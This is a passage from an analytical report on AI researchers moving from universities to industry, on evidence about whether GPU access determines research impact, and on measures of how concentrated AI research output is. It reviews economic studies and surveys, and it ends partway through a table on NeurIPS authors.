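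After 2017, more young researchers went to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of moves to these companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google introduced in a 2017 paper and which favoured companies with a lot of data and computing power. But the definition may account for some of the change, because Google was founded in 1998 and people who joined it would be counted in this group only after it turned 20 in 2018.

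It is unclear whether established professors leave for companies more often than for other universities. In 2021, 1.1% of older AI researchers left for industry. That is slightly more than the share of professors in all fields who change universities in a typical year, which is below 1% in Wapman and colleagues' data. But in the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, moves to other academic posts far outnumbered moves to non-academic jobs. The survey counts only faculty and covers all of computing, most of which is not AI.

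Using earlier editions of the same survey, CSET calculated that industry had taken between 11% and 18% of departing computer science faculty each year since 2003. In 2025, only about 7% of departing faculty took non-academic jobs. The survey therefore shows no sign that departures to industry were growing by then, but it can miss professors who take leave and keep their university posts.

### What researchers produce after leaving

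Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people who moved from one university to another. People who change jobs may be more ambitious or less settled than people who stay, and comparing two groups of movers removes some of that difference. In simplified form, their model is:

*yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₐₜ + Σₖ βₖDᵢₖ + εᵢₜ*

Here *yᵢₜ* is the output of person *i* in year *t*. *αᵢ* covers lasting differences between people, and *γₐₜ* covers whatever affects everyone of the same age and field in the same year. *Dᵢₖ* is 1 if the person moved to industry *k* years earlier, and *βₖ* is the difference associated with that move. For papers and patents, the model predicts the logarithm of the expected number. The estimate of *β₃* for papers is −1.04, and e^−1.04 is 0.35, so three years after moving to industry, people published 65% fewer papers than the comparison predicts.

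They also received 530% more patents and earned 63% more. The percentage for patents is so large because academics have so few. Before leaving, these researchers averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Other things being equal, a typical researcher would have gone from about two papers a year to 0.7, and from one patent every seventeen years to one about every three. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to eighteen times as many patents.

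Publishing was down 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later and 59% the year after that. A gradual decline is what one would expect if people kept publishing work they had finished at the university and then wrote fewer new papers.

### Selection, and what has changed since

The people who went to industry already differed from the comparison group. Before the move, they wrote 2.09 papers a year, compared with 3.39 for people who went to another university, and earned about 37% less. The model accounts for lasting differences like these, but not for changes in people's plans. Suppose two PhD students each write two papers a year. One decides to stop doing research and joins a bank, while the other becomes a professor. The first would have written fewer papers in any job, but the model counts the drop as an effect of the move.

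Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' output was diverging before the move. But they left out the year immediately before it, and a decision to give up research might affect a person's papers only around the time they leave. A second problem is that a move between universities can raise output. Someone who goes from a postdoc to a professorship gets students and start-up money, and the resulting papers widen the gap even if the person in industry publishes as much as before.

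Selection probably explains some of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. Companies pay people to build products and have commercial reasons to keep some results secret, so many of these jobs involve publishing less. Companies also patent work that a university lab might only publish, which would raise the number of patents even if the research stayed the same. Neither measure includes unpublished research, software or models.

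The estimates also apply only to people who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 and stayed for at least four years. The earnings and publication data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Companies have since become more secretive about their leading models, so people who leave universities now may publish even less. But those who left recently include senior mathematicians, economists and philosophers, whose careers may differ from those of the young computer scientists who dominate the earlier data.

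Akcigit and colleagues also don't compare universities by prestige. Their results support the claim that moving to industry reduces how much researchers publish, but can't show whether elite universities lose more than others.

### The students left behind

A departing professor also stops teaching. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to measure the effect on students by counting the AI start-ups those students later founded.

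A search of LinkedIn profiles found 211 tenured or tenure-track AI professors in North America who left their universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind hired 22 of the professors, more than any other company. At universities that lost professors, those leaving accounted for about 5% of citations to the AI faculty before 2012 and almost 19% in 2018. Carnegie Mellon, Washington and Berkeley, which have leading departments, lost the most professors.

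Gofman and Jin then counted 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI start-ups. They used this equation:

*ln(1 + Fⱼₜ) = αₜ + θⱼ + βDⱼₜ + φRⱼₜ + εⱼₜ*

*Fⱼₜ* is the number of founders who graduated from university *j* in year *t*, and *Dⱼₜ* is the average yearly share of its AI professors who left during the previous six years. *αₜ* accounts for changes that affect all universities, *θⱼ* accounts for lasting differences between them, such as distance from Silicon Valley, and *Rⱼₜ* is the computer science department's rank. The equation therefore tests whether a university produced fewer founders than usual, relative to other universities, after it lost professors.

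When departures of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation, the number of founders fell by about 5%. For a university with an average-sized AI faculty of seven, that rise is a little less than one departure in six years. Because the equation adds one to the number of founders, a 5% fall means about 0.08 fewer founders a year at an average university, or one every twelve years. Start-ups founded by the affected graduates also raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average, after a one-standard-deviation rise in tenured departures four to six years before graduation.

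Universities did not lose professors at random, so Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations:

- **Problems at the university or in its city.** These should also reduce other kinds of start-up, but the number and funding of non-AI technology start-ups did not change. Besides, 87% of the AI founders started their companies in a different city from their university.
- **Weaker students.** The best applicants might avoid a university that is losing professors. Gofman and Jin found 424 AI PhD students who had won prestigious fellowships, and their enrolment did not measurably fall after departures.
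- **Students following their professors.** Professors might hire students who would otherwise have founded companies. If so, recent departures should matter most, but the fall in founders followed departures four to six years before graduation.

Gofman and Jin conclude that students learned less about AI. In support, they found that the effect was strongest for deep learning professors and at the top ten computer science departments, and that it was larger for founders with master's degrees and PhDs than for those with only bachelor's degrees.

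Gofman and Jin's checks do not rule out the possibility that companies' demand for AI skills grew at particular universities. If Google builds ties with one department, it may first hire professors and later offer their students salaries that make founding a company less attractive. This hiring would not affect non-AI start-ups. They reply that recruiters would not need four to six years to discover a top department. That is reasonable, but the ties could strengthen slowly.

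The timing is also less clear for PhD students than for others. Gofman and Jin treat a departure four to six years before graduation as one that happened before the student enrolled. But a computer science PhD takes more than five years, so many of these students would already have enrolled and might have lost a supervisor. Losing a supervisor would still be a harm caused by the departure, but a different one from never having met the professor.

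The study doesn't measure research output. A university could produce fewer founders while its students published as much as before. It also counts departing professors without subtracting those hired to replace them.

### Departures in 2026

Professors in several fields joined AI companies in 2026. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张), which summarises reporting by The Information, names other professors. A philosophy blog post, *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (Leiter Reports, 2026), reports Levinstein's move. The evidence for Jelani Nelson, who chairs Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, is weaker because it comes from a personal report,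 *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* (Wu, 2026).

| Professor | University | Field | Company | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | Mathematics | OpenAI | On leave | Tiku |
| Chad Jones | Stanford | Economics | Anthropic | On leave | Tiku |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia | Economics | Anthropic | On leave | Tiku |
| Alex Imas | Chicago | Economics | Google | On leave | Tiku |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | AI | Meta | Unclear | 张 |
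| Bo Li | Illinois | AI | Meta | Not given | 张 |
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | AI | Google DeepMind | On sabbatical | 张 |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois | Philosophy | Anthropic | Leaving after a period of leave | Leiter Reports |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley | Computer science | Anthropic | On leave | Wu |

爱范儿 cites a rough tally by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. For scale, CSET estimated from late-2021 data that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States could supervise AI research at PhD level. The two figures can't be used to calculate a departure rate, because the 80 include people from other fields and some who left universities long ago.

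Six of the nine professors in the table are on leave or sabbatical and could return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply this year and that most colleagues who had gone to AI companies on sabbatical would probably stay there. He said that professors who had worked with a company's equipment would find it very hard to go back to supervising graduate students who have very little. Levinstein's leave at Anthropic became permanent, but it is too early to know how many of the others will leave for good.

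### Joint appointments

A professor can also work for a company while keeping a university post. Yann LeCun, for example, ran Facebook's AI laboratory from 2013 and remained a professor at New York University. Of the 211 professors in Gofman and Jin's study, 70 kept their university affiliation. Supporters of joint appointments hope these professors will keep teaching and supervising PhD students while they use the company's GPUs.

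Outside work seems to have become somewhat more common in the late 2010s. Akcigit and colleagues found that 9.9% of academic AI researchers had a second job between 2001 and 2016, compared with 11.5% between 2017 and 2021. The true figures are probably higher, because their data leave out consulting. Second jobs also vary in how much time they take. CSET reported that some professors spend only 10% to 20% of their time at a company, but that newer arrangements tend to be closer to full-time. In those cases, a university may still list the professor on its website but get little teaching or research from them.

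Professors disagree about whether companies now offer these arrangements less often. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to let established academics keep at least a part-time university post. NYU's Bari told the magazine that competition for researchers had made this less common, but other professors said they had seen no change. The leaves taken in 2026 are consistent with both accounts. A university that grants leave may get the professor back, but nobody does the job full-time in the meantime.

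### Who fills the empty posts

The effect of a professor's departure depends on where the replacement comes from. Suppose Stanford loses someone to Meta and hires a replacement from Illinois, which then hires one from a less prestigious university. Stanford recovers, but the last university in the chain is left with an empty post. Departures to companies and competition among universities would then be parts of the same process, and the poorest departments would lose professors even though Meta never hired from them.

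Elite departments may replace some professors by hiring from poorer ones, since many new assistant professors in computing come from another university. But neither the Computing Research Association's figures nor CSET's analysis connects each new professor with the person they replaced, so these sources can't show how often this happens. CSET notes that if two universities each hired a professor from the other, both searches would count as successes although the total number of professors had not changed.

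CSET doubts that companies are the main reason computer science departments are short of teachers. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of students in the departments it studied tripled to about 182,000, while faculty grew by only 43%. Departments filled 70% to 80% of tenure-track openings in most years from 2008 onwards. CSET argues that they would have found it harder to fill posts after 2012 if companies were taking too many professors. In 2025, departments still filled 78% of openings for assistant professors.

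University departments also hire from companies. About one in eight of their hires for faculty and academic research posts in 2018 and 2019 came from the private sector. In a 2020 survey, 32% of departments had lost faculty to industry and 38% had hired from it, although CSET thinks that more AI experts overall move from universities to industry than the other way.

In a 2020 survey of 398 PhD students specialising in AI, 71% were still interested in academic research careers, though more (90%) were interested in industry research. CSET concluded that universities had created too few posts, probably because their budgets are rigid.

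This is a good argument about teaching but a weaker one about research. A department that replaces a leading professor with a new PhD has filled the post and can offer the same number of courses, but it may have lost much of its research in that area. Fill rates also leave out posts that a department never advertises because it can't pay enough to attract anyone. Senior people may also be harder to replace than the average fill rate suggests. In a survey cited by CSET, 89% of 111 AI researchers and university leaders said it was difficult or very difficult to recruit and keep academic staff in AI.

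### What companies share

Researchers who join companies can still add to public knowledge. Google employees published the transformer paper openly, and academics built many studies on Google's language model BERT. Companies also turn research into products that reach far more people than a paper would. CSET says that people who move between universities and companies help ideas spread, and that two-thirds of computer science departments report significant research funding from industry.

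The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* takes the opposite view and argues that AI research comes under a company's control when academics leave to join it. The foundation, which supports open-source software, cites Berkeley labs that ran for five years at a time and produced Spark and Ray, two widely used open systems for computing on many machines. It says academics now leave before such projects mature. This loss is plausible, but the foundation's main statistical evidence is Gofman and Jin's study, which did not measure open-source work.

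Open-weight models are a more direct example. According to 张, a PhD student in the group developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left Stanford for Meta. Jennifer Chayes, who leads Berkeley's college of computing, argues that Western countries will find it harder to compete with Chinese open models if the best researchers keep joining companies that build closed ones. Whether a departure reduces openness therefore depends on the new employer's policy, which can change after the researcher arrives.

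Some economists suspect that companies hire researchers partly to keep them away from competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* describes a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian that supports this claim with a formal model and an empirical test. If they are right, some of the research that universities lose is never done anywhere. The centre is sceptical and warns that economists tend to blame monopoly for business practices they don't understand. A company might also keep a researcher who has produced little because research is uncertain, or because it expects to need the person later.

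### Reasons to stay

Many academics turn these jobs down. One at NYU told *Fortune* that commitments at the university came first, despite many offers from industry. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives a public-interest reason for declining: if professors and students keep leaving for AI companies, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. A company can employ excellent experts on its own technology, but outsiders have less reason to trust those experts' conclusions about it.

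Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that strong institutions do more for science than individual stars, because they make many people more productive and outlast any one career. Its examples include the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves and a company laboratory, Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold to predict protein structures. On this view, a university that loses a famous professor should spend its money on shared equipment and support for the people who remain, rather than on matching the company's offer.

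AlphaFold has since become an example of how quickly a company can change direction. 爱范儿, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors over the past year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left the company. Google says it has widened its scientific work rather than abandoned it. A tenured professor whose university changed its priorities might lose money or students, but could usually keep working on the same problem.

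## The view that influential research does not need the most computing power

Some researchers accept that companies and rich universities have far more GPUs than everyone else, but doubt that this explains much about whose work is influential. They think most projects need skilled people and good ideas more than extra GPUs. The main evidence is a survey of AI researchers and two studies of published papers. It shows fairly clearly that a group with modest hardware can do influential work, but is weaker evidence that poorer universities often do.

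### What researchers think they lack

In mid-2022, researchers at CSET asked people who work on AI in the United States what held their projects back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The researchers collected email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI conferences and journals, and for 3,894 people in AI jobs at companies. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, so fewer than 2% replied if everyone on the list got an invitation. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

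Respondents considered the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, while only 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power and 51% of unique data. These ratings don't show which inputs were scarce, and respondents may have rated skills highly partly because the skills were their own.

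A better question was what respondents would spend the money on first if their project's budget doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy computing power, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Most respondents therefore expected more people to increase output more than more equipment would.

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power. In the previous two years, 43% had never turned down a project because they had too few GPUs, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. A shortage of GPUs therefore seems to change projects more often than it stops them, as when a group tests its idea on a smaller model.

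In a survey by Gelles and colleagues, academics and company researchers gave similar answers about computing. Academics had spent less money on computing for their largest project, but there was no significant difference in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, whatever its speed, so academics may have done less computing if their chips were slower. Academics were more likely to report that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of computing power would limit their contributions over the next decade. According to CSET's summary of the survey, most academics did not see computing as a major reason to leave for industry, so professors who moved partly for a company's GPUs may be unusual.

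Respondents who used a lot of computing power were more worried about getting enough, and the heaviest academic users were the most worried. This may be because researchers choose subjects that suit their equipment. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher can truthfully report that GPUs don't limit their projects, even though a lack of GPUs helped to decide what they study. The survey also missed anyone who had given up on AI research, or never started, because they lacked chips.

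In 2022, 59% of survey respondents strongly agreed that more computing power had driven the past decade's progress. Only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's, while 53% expected better algorithms to do so. These answers predate ChatGPT. Since then, expectations have changed and companies have multiplied their spending on chips.

Gelles and colleagues invited people from universities at every level of the QS ranking but did not compare their answers by rank. A Stanford professor and a professor at a teaching college may both want to hire, but only the Stanford professor may have a computing cluster for the new hire to use. If researchers are the scarcest input, elite universities still have an advantage because they can pay for more of them.

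### GPUs and citations in language processing

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Shuai Chen and three colleagues, tests whether computing power largely determines influence, using 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. If it does, the papers that used the most hardware should have most of the citations.

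Chen and colleagues used a language model to find the type and number of GPUs in the text of each paper. They left out the introduction and the discussion of earlier work, where a paper might mention somebody else's hardware. They also annotated 400 papers by hand to check the results. On a scale that penalises both missed and false answers and has a maximum of 1, the model scored 0.88 for getting type and number right together. They then calculated each paper's GPU capability:

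*capability = largest value of (number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU)*

If a paper describes one experiment on two A100s and another on eight, only the larger experiment counts toward the paper's capability. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision that Chen and colleagues use, so the paper's capability is 8 × 312 trillion, or 2,496 trillion operations per second. The measure doesn't include how long the GPUs ran, so a group that used all eight for an afternoon gets the same figure as one that used them for three months.

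Most papers used modest hardware. The median capability of that hardware rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which equals four A100 GPUs. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, only about 12% used nine or more.

Chen and colleagues looked at the fifth of papers with the highest computing capability in each year from 2020 to 2023. These papers had 83.9% to 89.9% of all the capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the conference awards. On average, a paper in the top fifth had 21 to 36 times as much computing capability as a paper outside it, but 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations.

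The comparison shows that citations rise much more slowly than hardware, but it does not show that hardware is useless. The two shares would match only if a paper with thirty times the GPUs got thirty times the citations, which hardly anyone expects. Papers in the top fifth were 59% more likely than the rest to be among the most cited tenth for their conference and year (14.5% compared with 9.1%), though most of the highly cited papers came from outside the top fifth.

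### What ten times the hardware predicts

Papers with more GPUs may also have larger teams or more popular subjects. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues fitted a regression to 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023. In simplified form, it is:

*citation percentile = α + β × log₁₀(capability) + controls + ε*

The citation percentile ranks each paper against others on the same topic in the same year. The model controls for conference and year, topic, team size and number of organisations. Because the logarithm has base 10, *β* is the difference in percentile associated with ten times the capability, estimated at 3.52 percentage points. If a paper that used four A100s was at the 50th percentile, the model would put a similar paper that used forty between the 53rd and the 54th.

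Adding hardware capability to the model raised its R², the share of the variation between papers that it accounts for, by 0.0042. Hardware therefore accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in citation rank beyond what the controls already explained. Knowing how many GPUs a group had barely helps predict how its paper will rank. But an effect can still matter when R² is small if the outcome depends on many other things, as citations do.

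The size of the association depends heavily on how one measures success. The table shows the difference that goes with ten times the capability.

| Measure | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile within topic and year | +3.5 points | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| Citation percentile, using the OpenAlex database's fields | +1.3 points (not significant) | −0.5 to 3.0 |
| Expected number of citations | +61% | 36% to 90% |
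| Chance of being in the most cited tenth | +3.8 points | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Chance of an award | +0.9 points (not significant) | 0.0 to 1.7 |

A gain of 61% in expected citations can be consistent with a gain of 3.5 percentile points because a percentile reflects only a paper's rank. A paper with 3,000 citations may rank barely above one with 300, but it adds ten times as much to the average. The difference between the two figures suggests that more hardware goes with a better chance of a very highly cited paper and makes less difference to an ordinary one. The 61% may be the more relevant figure for a university that hopes to produce a few famous results.

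The percentile result held up in further tests. The estimate fell from 3.1 points to 2.7 when Chen and colleagues also accounted for authors' earlier citations and institutions' reputations, in a slightly smaller sample. They found a similar association, of 4.6 points, among papers accepted to the conferences' secondary "Findings" track.

Controlling for topic may hide part of the effect, however. Papers on AI agents, code and language modelling used more hardware than papers on grammar or sentiment, so a group without GPUs may have to avoid the more demanding topics. Comparing papers only within a topic leaves out what the group loses by avoiding them. The capability measure is also rough, and random errors in it would usually make the association look weaker than it is.

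### Counting chips or counting operations

Hao and colleagues reached a similar overall conclusion using a different method in their study of foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024. They searched 34,828 accepted papers at eight conferences and found 5,889 on foundation models. Adding papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight conferences, brought the total to 6,517. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, because few papers report how many GPUs were used.

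The median of four GPUs per paper fits the view that most researchers can manage with modest equipment. In the survey, about half or more of each year's projects used between one and four GPUs. That share stayed fairly steady while papers on foundation models grew from 2% of the conferences' papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Few of these projects trained a model from scratch, which needs far more GPUs, and only 13% of the papers were mainly about that stage. Nearly half studied how finished models behave or how to run them, and 36% adapted existing models.

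Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs and citations. The correlation was stronger when they measured hardware in operations per second, which accounts for the speed of each chip. They published no coefficients for either correlation, so readers can't tell how much stronger it was.

Chen and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. When they analyzed the number of GPUs and their generation separately, the number predicted success more consistently. Having ten times as many GPUs was associated with a 4.6-point higher citation percentile and 1.7 times the odds of an award, while newer chips made no detectable difference to awards.

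The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks, because the two teams made different comparisons. Hao and colleagues compared unadjusted averages. Institutions with the fastest chips are often large companies or rich universities, and their papers may attract citations because of the institution's name, its staff or the conferences where it publishes. Chen and colleagues compared papers from the same conference and year and adjusted for topic and team size, which removes some of these differences. They also divided chip speed into two categories, older and newer, whereas operations per second combine the speed and number of chips in one figure. One dataset covers all of language processing from 2020, while the other covers only foundation models but includes general machine-learning conferences.

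Both teams agree that more hardware is associated with somewhat more citations, but that many highly cited papers come from groups without much hardware.

### Using models that others have trained

A group with four GPUs can work on large language models mainly because somebody else has paid to train them. It can download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and then test, modify or train it a little further. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it can run on a single gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Training a recent model of that size from scratch on a typical academic's four GPUs would take years.

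Researchers now use open-weight language models on a large scale. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used a language model in their research between January 2023 and June 2026. Some used one family of models, such as GPT or Llama, and these are more often applications. Others used several families, and these tend to compare models and are closer to AI research. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the papers with one family used an open-weight model, and 87.2% of the papers with several used at least one.

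Open-weight models were already common in other kinds of scientific work. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that 78% of the foundation models scientists adopted since 2019 were open, counting image models as well as text models. But use of closed models was growing faster.

Open-weight models reduce the cost of taking part, but academics depend on what companies decide to publish. In Hao and colleagues' data, which end in 2024, Meta's Llama was the most used family. By 2026, Llama appeared in 8.6% of the papers with one family, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 22.0%. Dunivin found that Chinese models accounted for most of the recent growth, and that researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely to choose them.

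Some academics instead pay for each use of closed models through a company's website or programming interface. Their papers may report no GPUs, although every experiment ran in a company's data centre. Chen and colleagues point out that this research depends on computing power that their measure doesn't count. The budget for access limits how many experiments such a group can run, so a richer university can still afford more.

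### Research that never reaches a conference

Chen and colleagues could calculate capability for only 38.5% of the papers they studied, because the rest did not give both the type and number of GPUs. They found that company involvement and collaboration did little to predict which papers gave this information. That is reassuring, but papers without it may differ in other ways. Hao and colleagues' survey showed that even the numbers papers report often leave out failed experiments.

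A bigger problem is that both studies mainly cover papers accepted by conferences. Suppose reviewers accept a paper with small experiments only if its idea is in the top tenth, but accept one with large experiments if its idea is in the top third. Two groups each have a hundred ideas, with the same range of quality. The group with few GPUs publishes ten papers, and the group with many GPUs publishes 33. The first group's average paper may well attract more citations than the second's. Researchers who studied only the accepted papers would then conclude that GPUs add nothing, even though the extra GPUs had more than tripled the second group's output.

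The evidence suggests that reviewers' preference for large experiments is weaker than in this example. The papers that ICLR rejected used fewer GPUs on average than those it accepted, but the two distributions were very similar. However, ICLR was the only one of the eight conferences that published its rejected papers, and few of those papers included GPU numbers. A study of submissions also cannot include projects that people never began because they lacked the equipment.

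Citations also measure only one kind of success. A paper that discovers a flaw in a leading model may get hundreds of citations, but the company that built the model still decides what happens to it. Companies build nearly all notable models, so the citation studies are consistent with the view that universities have lost the ability to build the most capable systems.

### A cheap method from a rich university

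Influence can also be judged by whether the companies that build large models adopt an idea. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024, and estimated the computing power used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100 GPUs.

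Eight H100s are still more than six times as fast as a typical academic's four A100s. Barnett gives a hardware speed for 23 of the innovations, and four A100s would have been fast enough for only eight of those. One of the eight was the original transformer, which Google's researchers developed on eight much older chips even though the company had a huge budget.

Barnett attributes seven of the 36 innovations to academia. One of these is FlashAttention, which researchers at Stanford developed in 2022 with a colleague at the University at Buffalo. It speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares every word or word fragment in a text with every other. A text with 8,000 of them requires 64 million comparisons. Earlier programs wrote the whole table of results to the GPU's main memory and then read it back, so the chip spent much of its time waiting. FlashAttention divides the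 table into blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals from block to block, so it never has to store the whole table.

The new method gives mathematically the same answer as the old one, so the Stanford group did not need to train a giant model to find out whether it was less accurate. The group mainly had to show that the program ran faster and used less memory. Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments took 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations on hardware about as fast as eight A100s. That would take about three days at full speed, but real programs run well below full speed, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts.

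FlashAttention is good evidence that a university can influence the largest models without a large cluster, but weak evidence that a less prestigious university can do the same. Stanford is one of the five universities that have trained the most US professors, and it was among the five institutions with the most papers in Hao and colleagues' data. Its researchers had excellent colleagues and students, and other people were likely to notice their work. They also used about twice as many GPUs as a typical academic has. The example supports the idea that people matter more than chips, but talented researchers tend to be at rich universities.

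AdamW, another of the seven, is a better example for universities outside the elite. It is a small change to the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used it. Two researchers at the University of Freiburg in Germany, which QS ranks well outside its top 100, published it in 2017. Their hardware was about as fast as a single A100. Barnett records only the sector and country of each innovation, so the list doesn't show how often universities like Freiburg succeed.

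One of the academic innovations, a way of choosing better training data towards the end of a run, took about 200 times as many operations as FlashAttention. Barnett counts only the first paper on each idea, and showing that an idea still works in a very large model can take much more computing power. Usually only a company has the resources for that step, so an academic may have to persuade one to try the idea.

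Innovations that need little computing power may be getting rarer. Among the 36 innovations, the speed of the hardware that researchers used roughly doubled each year, and the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold each year, leaving aside experiments that needed almost none. Part of this growth may reflect what companies had available rather than what the ideas required. If the growth continues, the median innovation of 2028 will come from a group with about 1,000 H100s, nearly as many GPUs as Harvard's Kempner cluster has now.

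## Whether research output is becoming more concentrated

If expensive GPUs are pushing most universities out of AI research, a small group of institutions should be producing a growing share of it. If elite universities lead because they pay more junior researchers, their share should change only as fast as their staff numbers do. If researchers are leaving for companies, research output should shift from universities of every rank to companies. And if influential work needs only modest hardware, GPUs could become much more concentrated without research output doing the same.

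According to recent data, Asian universities have replaced several American companies and universities among the leading institutions since 2022. There is much less evidence on whether the leading institutions now produce a larger share of total research output.

### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-*k* share, the percentage of all papers that come from the *k* largest institutions. It doesn't show how papers are spread among the rest.

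The Gini coefficient compares every institution with every other:

*G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)*

Here *xᵢ* is the number of papers from institution *i*, *n* is the number of institutions and *x̄* is the average number of papers per institution. The coefficient is 0 if all institutions publish equally and approaches 1 if one of many institutions publishes nearly all the papers. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) applies it instead to citations at AI conferences, where a high value means that a few papers get most of the citations.

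The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the institutions' shares:

*H = Σᵢ sᵢ²*

Squaring each institution's share of papers gives large institutions most of the weight. An institution with 40% of the papers adds 0.16 to the index, while one with 5% adds 0.0025.

Suppose five universities together publish 100 papers in one year: 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10. Ten years later the total is still 100, and the first two still publish 40 and 20. The other three have fallen to 5 each, and five newcomers also publish 5 each.

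| Measure | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | 60% | 60% | None |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.42 | More concentrated |
| Herfindahl index | 0.26 | 0.22 | Less concentrated |

The Gini coefficient rises because there are now eight small universities far below the top two, but the Herfindahl index falls because a university that had 20 papers now publishes fewer, and smaller ones have taken the share it lost.

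The Gini coefficient also depends on whether the first year's data include the newcomers. If they are included with zero papers each, the coefficient starts at 0.64 and falls to 0.42. A study that includes only institutions with at least one paper can therefore find growing inequality just because more universities have started to publish. This is a real risk in a field growing as fast as AI. ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, up from 3,704 in 2025 (ICLR, 2026).

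### What researchers count

Estimates of the number of AI publications in 2024 differ by a factor of ten. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* describes a report that found 60,000. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, found more than 600,000 by searching a publication database for 203 terms, some as broad as "image processing" and "virtual reality".

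Counts of researchers vary widely too. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. AI CERTs, a certification company, cites one study that found 53,000 in China and 63,000 in the United States, and another that found 105,000 and 94,000.

Crediting only first authors favours the places where students work, because the first author usually did most of the work. Crediting senior authors favours the places that employ well-known professors. If a student at Zhejiang University writes a paper with a supervisor at Stanford, first-author counting credits Zhejiang and senior-author counting credits Stanford. Some counts credit both. For example, Data Party THU's *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers* credits 549 oral papers to four regions, although the conference had only 223, according to Paper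 Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

Notable models are much more concentrated than papers. OpenAI built 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 20%. Tsinghua University, which had the most papers at ICLR in 2026, had an author on about 6% of the conference's papers. The leading country also depends on the measure. China leads in papers, but AI CERTs attributes 40 notable models to US institutions and 15 to Chinese ones.

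### Where leading researchers trained and work

The best data on where AI researchers work come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). The NeurIPS conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 people in 2025, and the study covers the 10,280 of them whose careers Ma and Yang could trace from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools, and people checked the results.

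The study repeats earlier work on the 2019 and 2022 conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results for 2019, which come from a sample of only 675 authors.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
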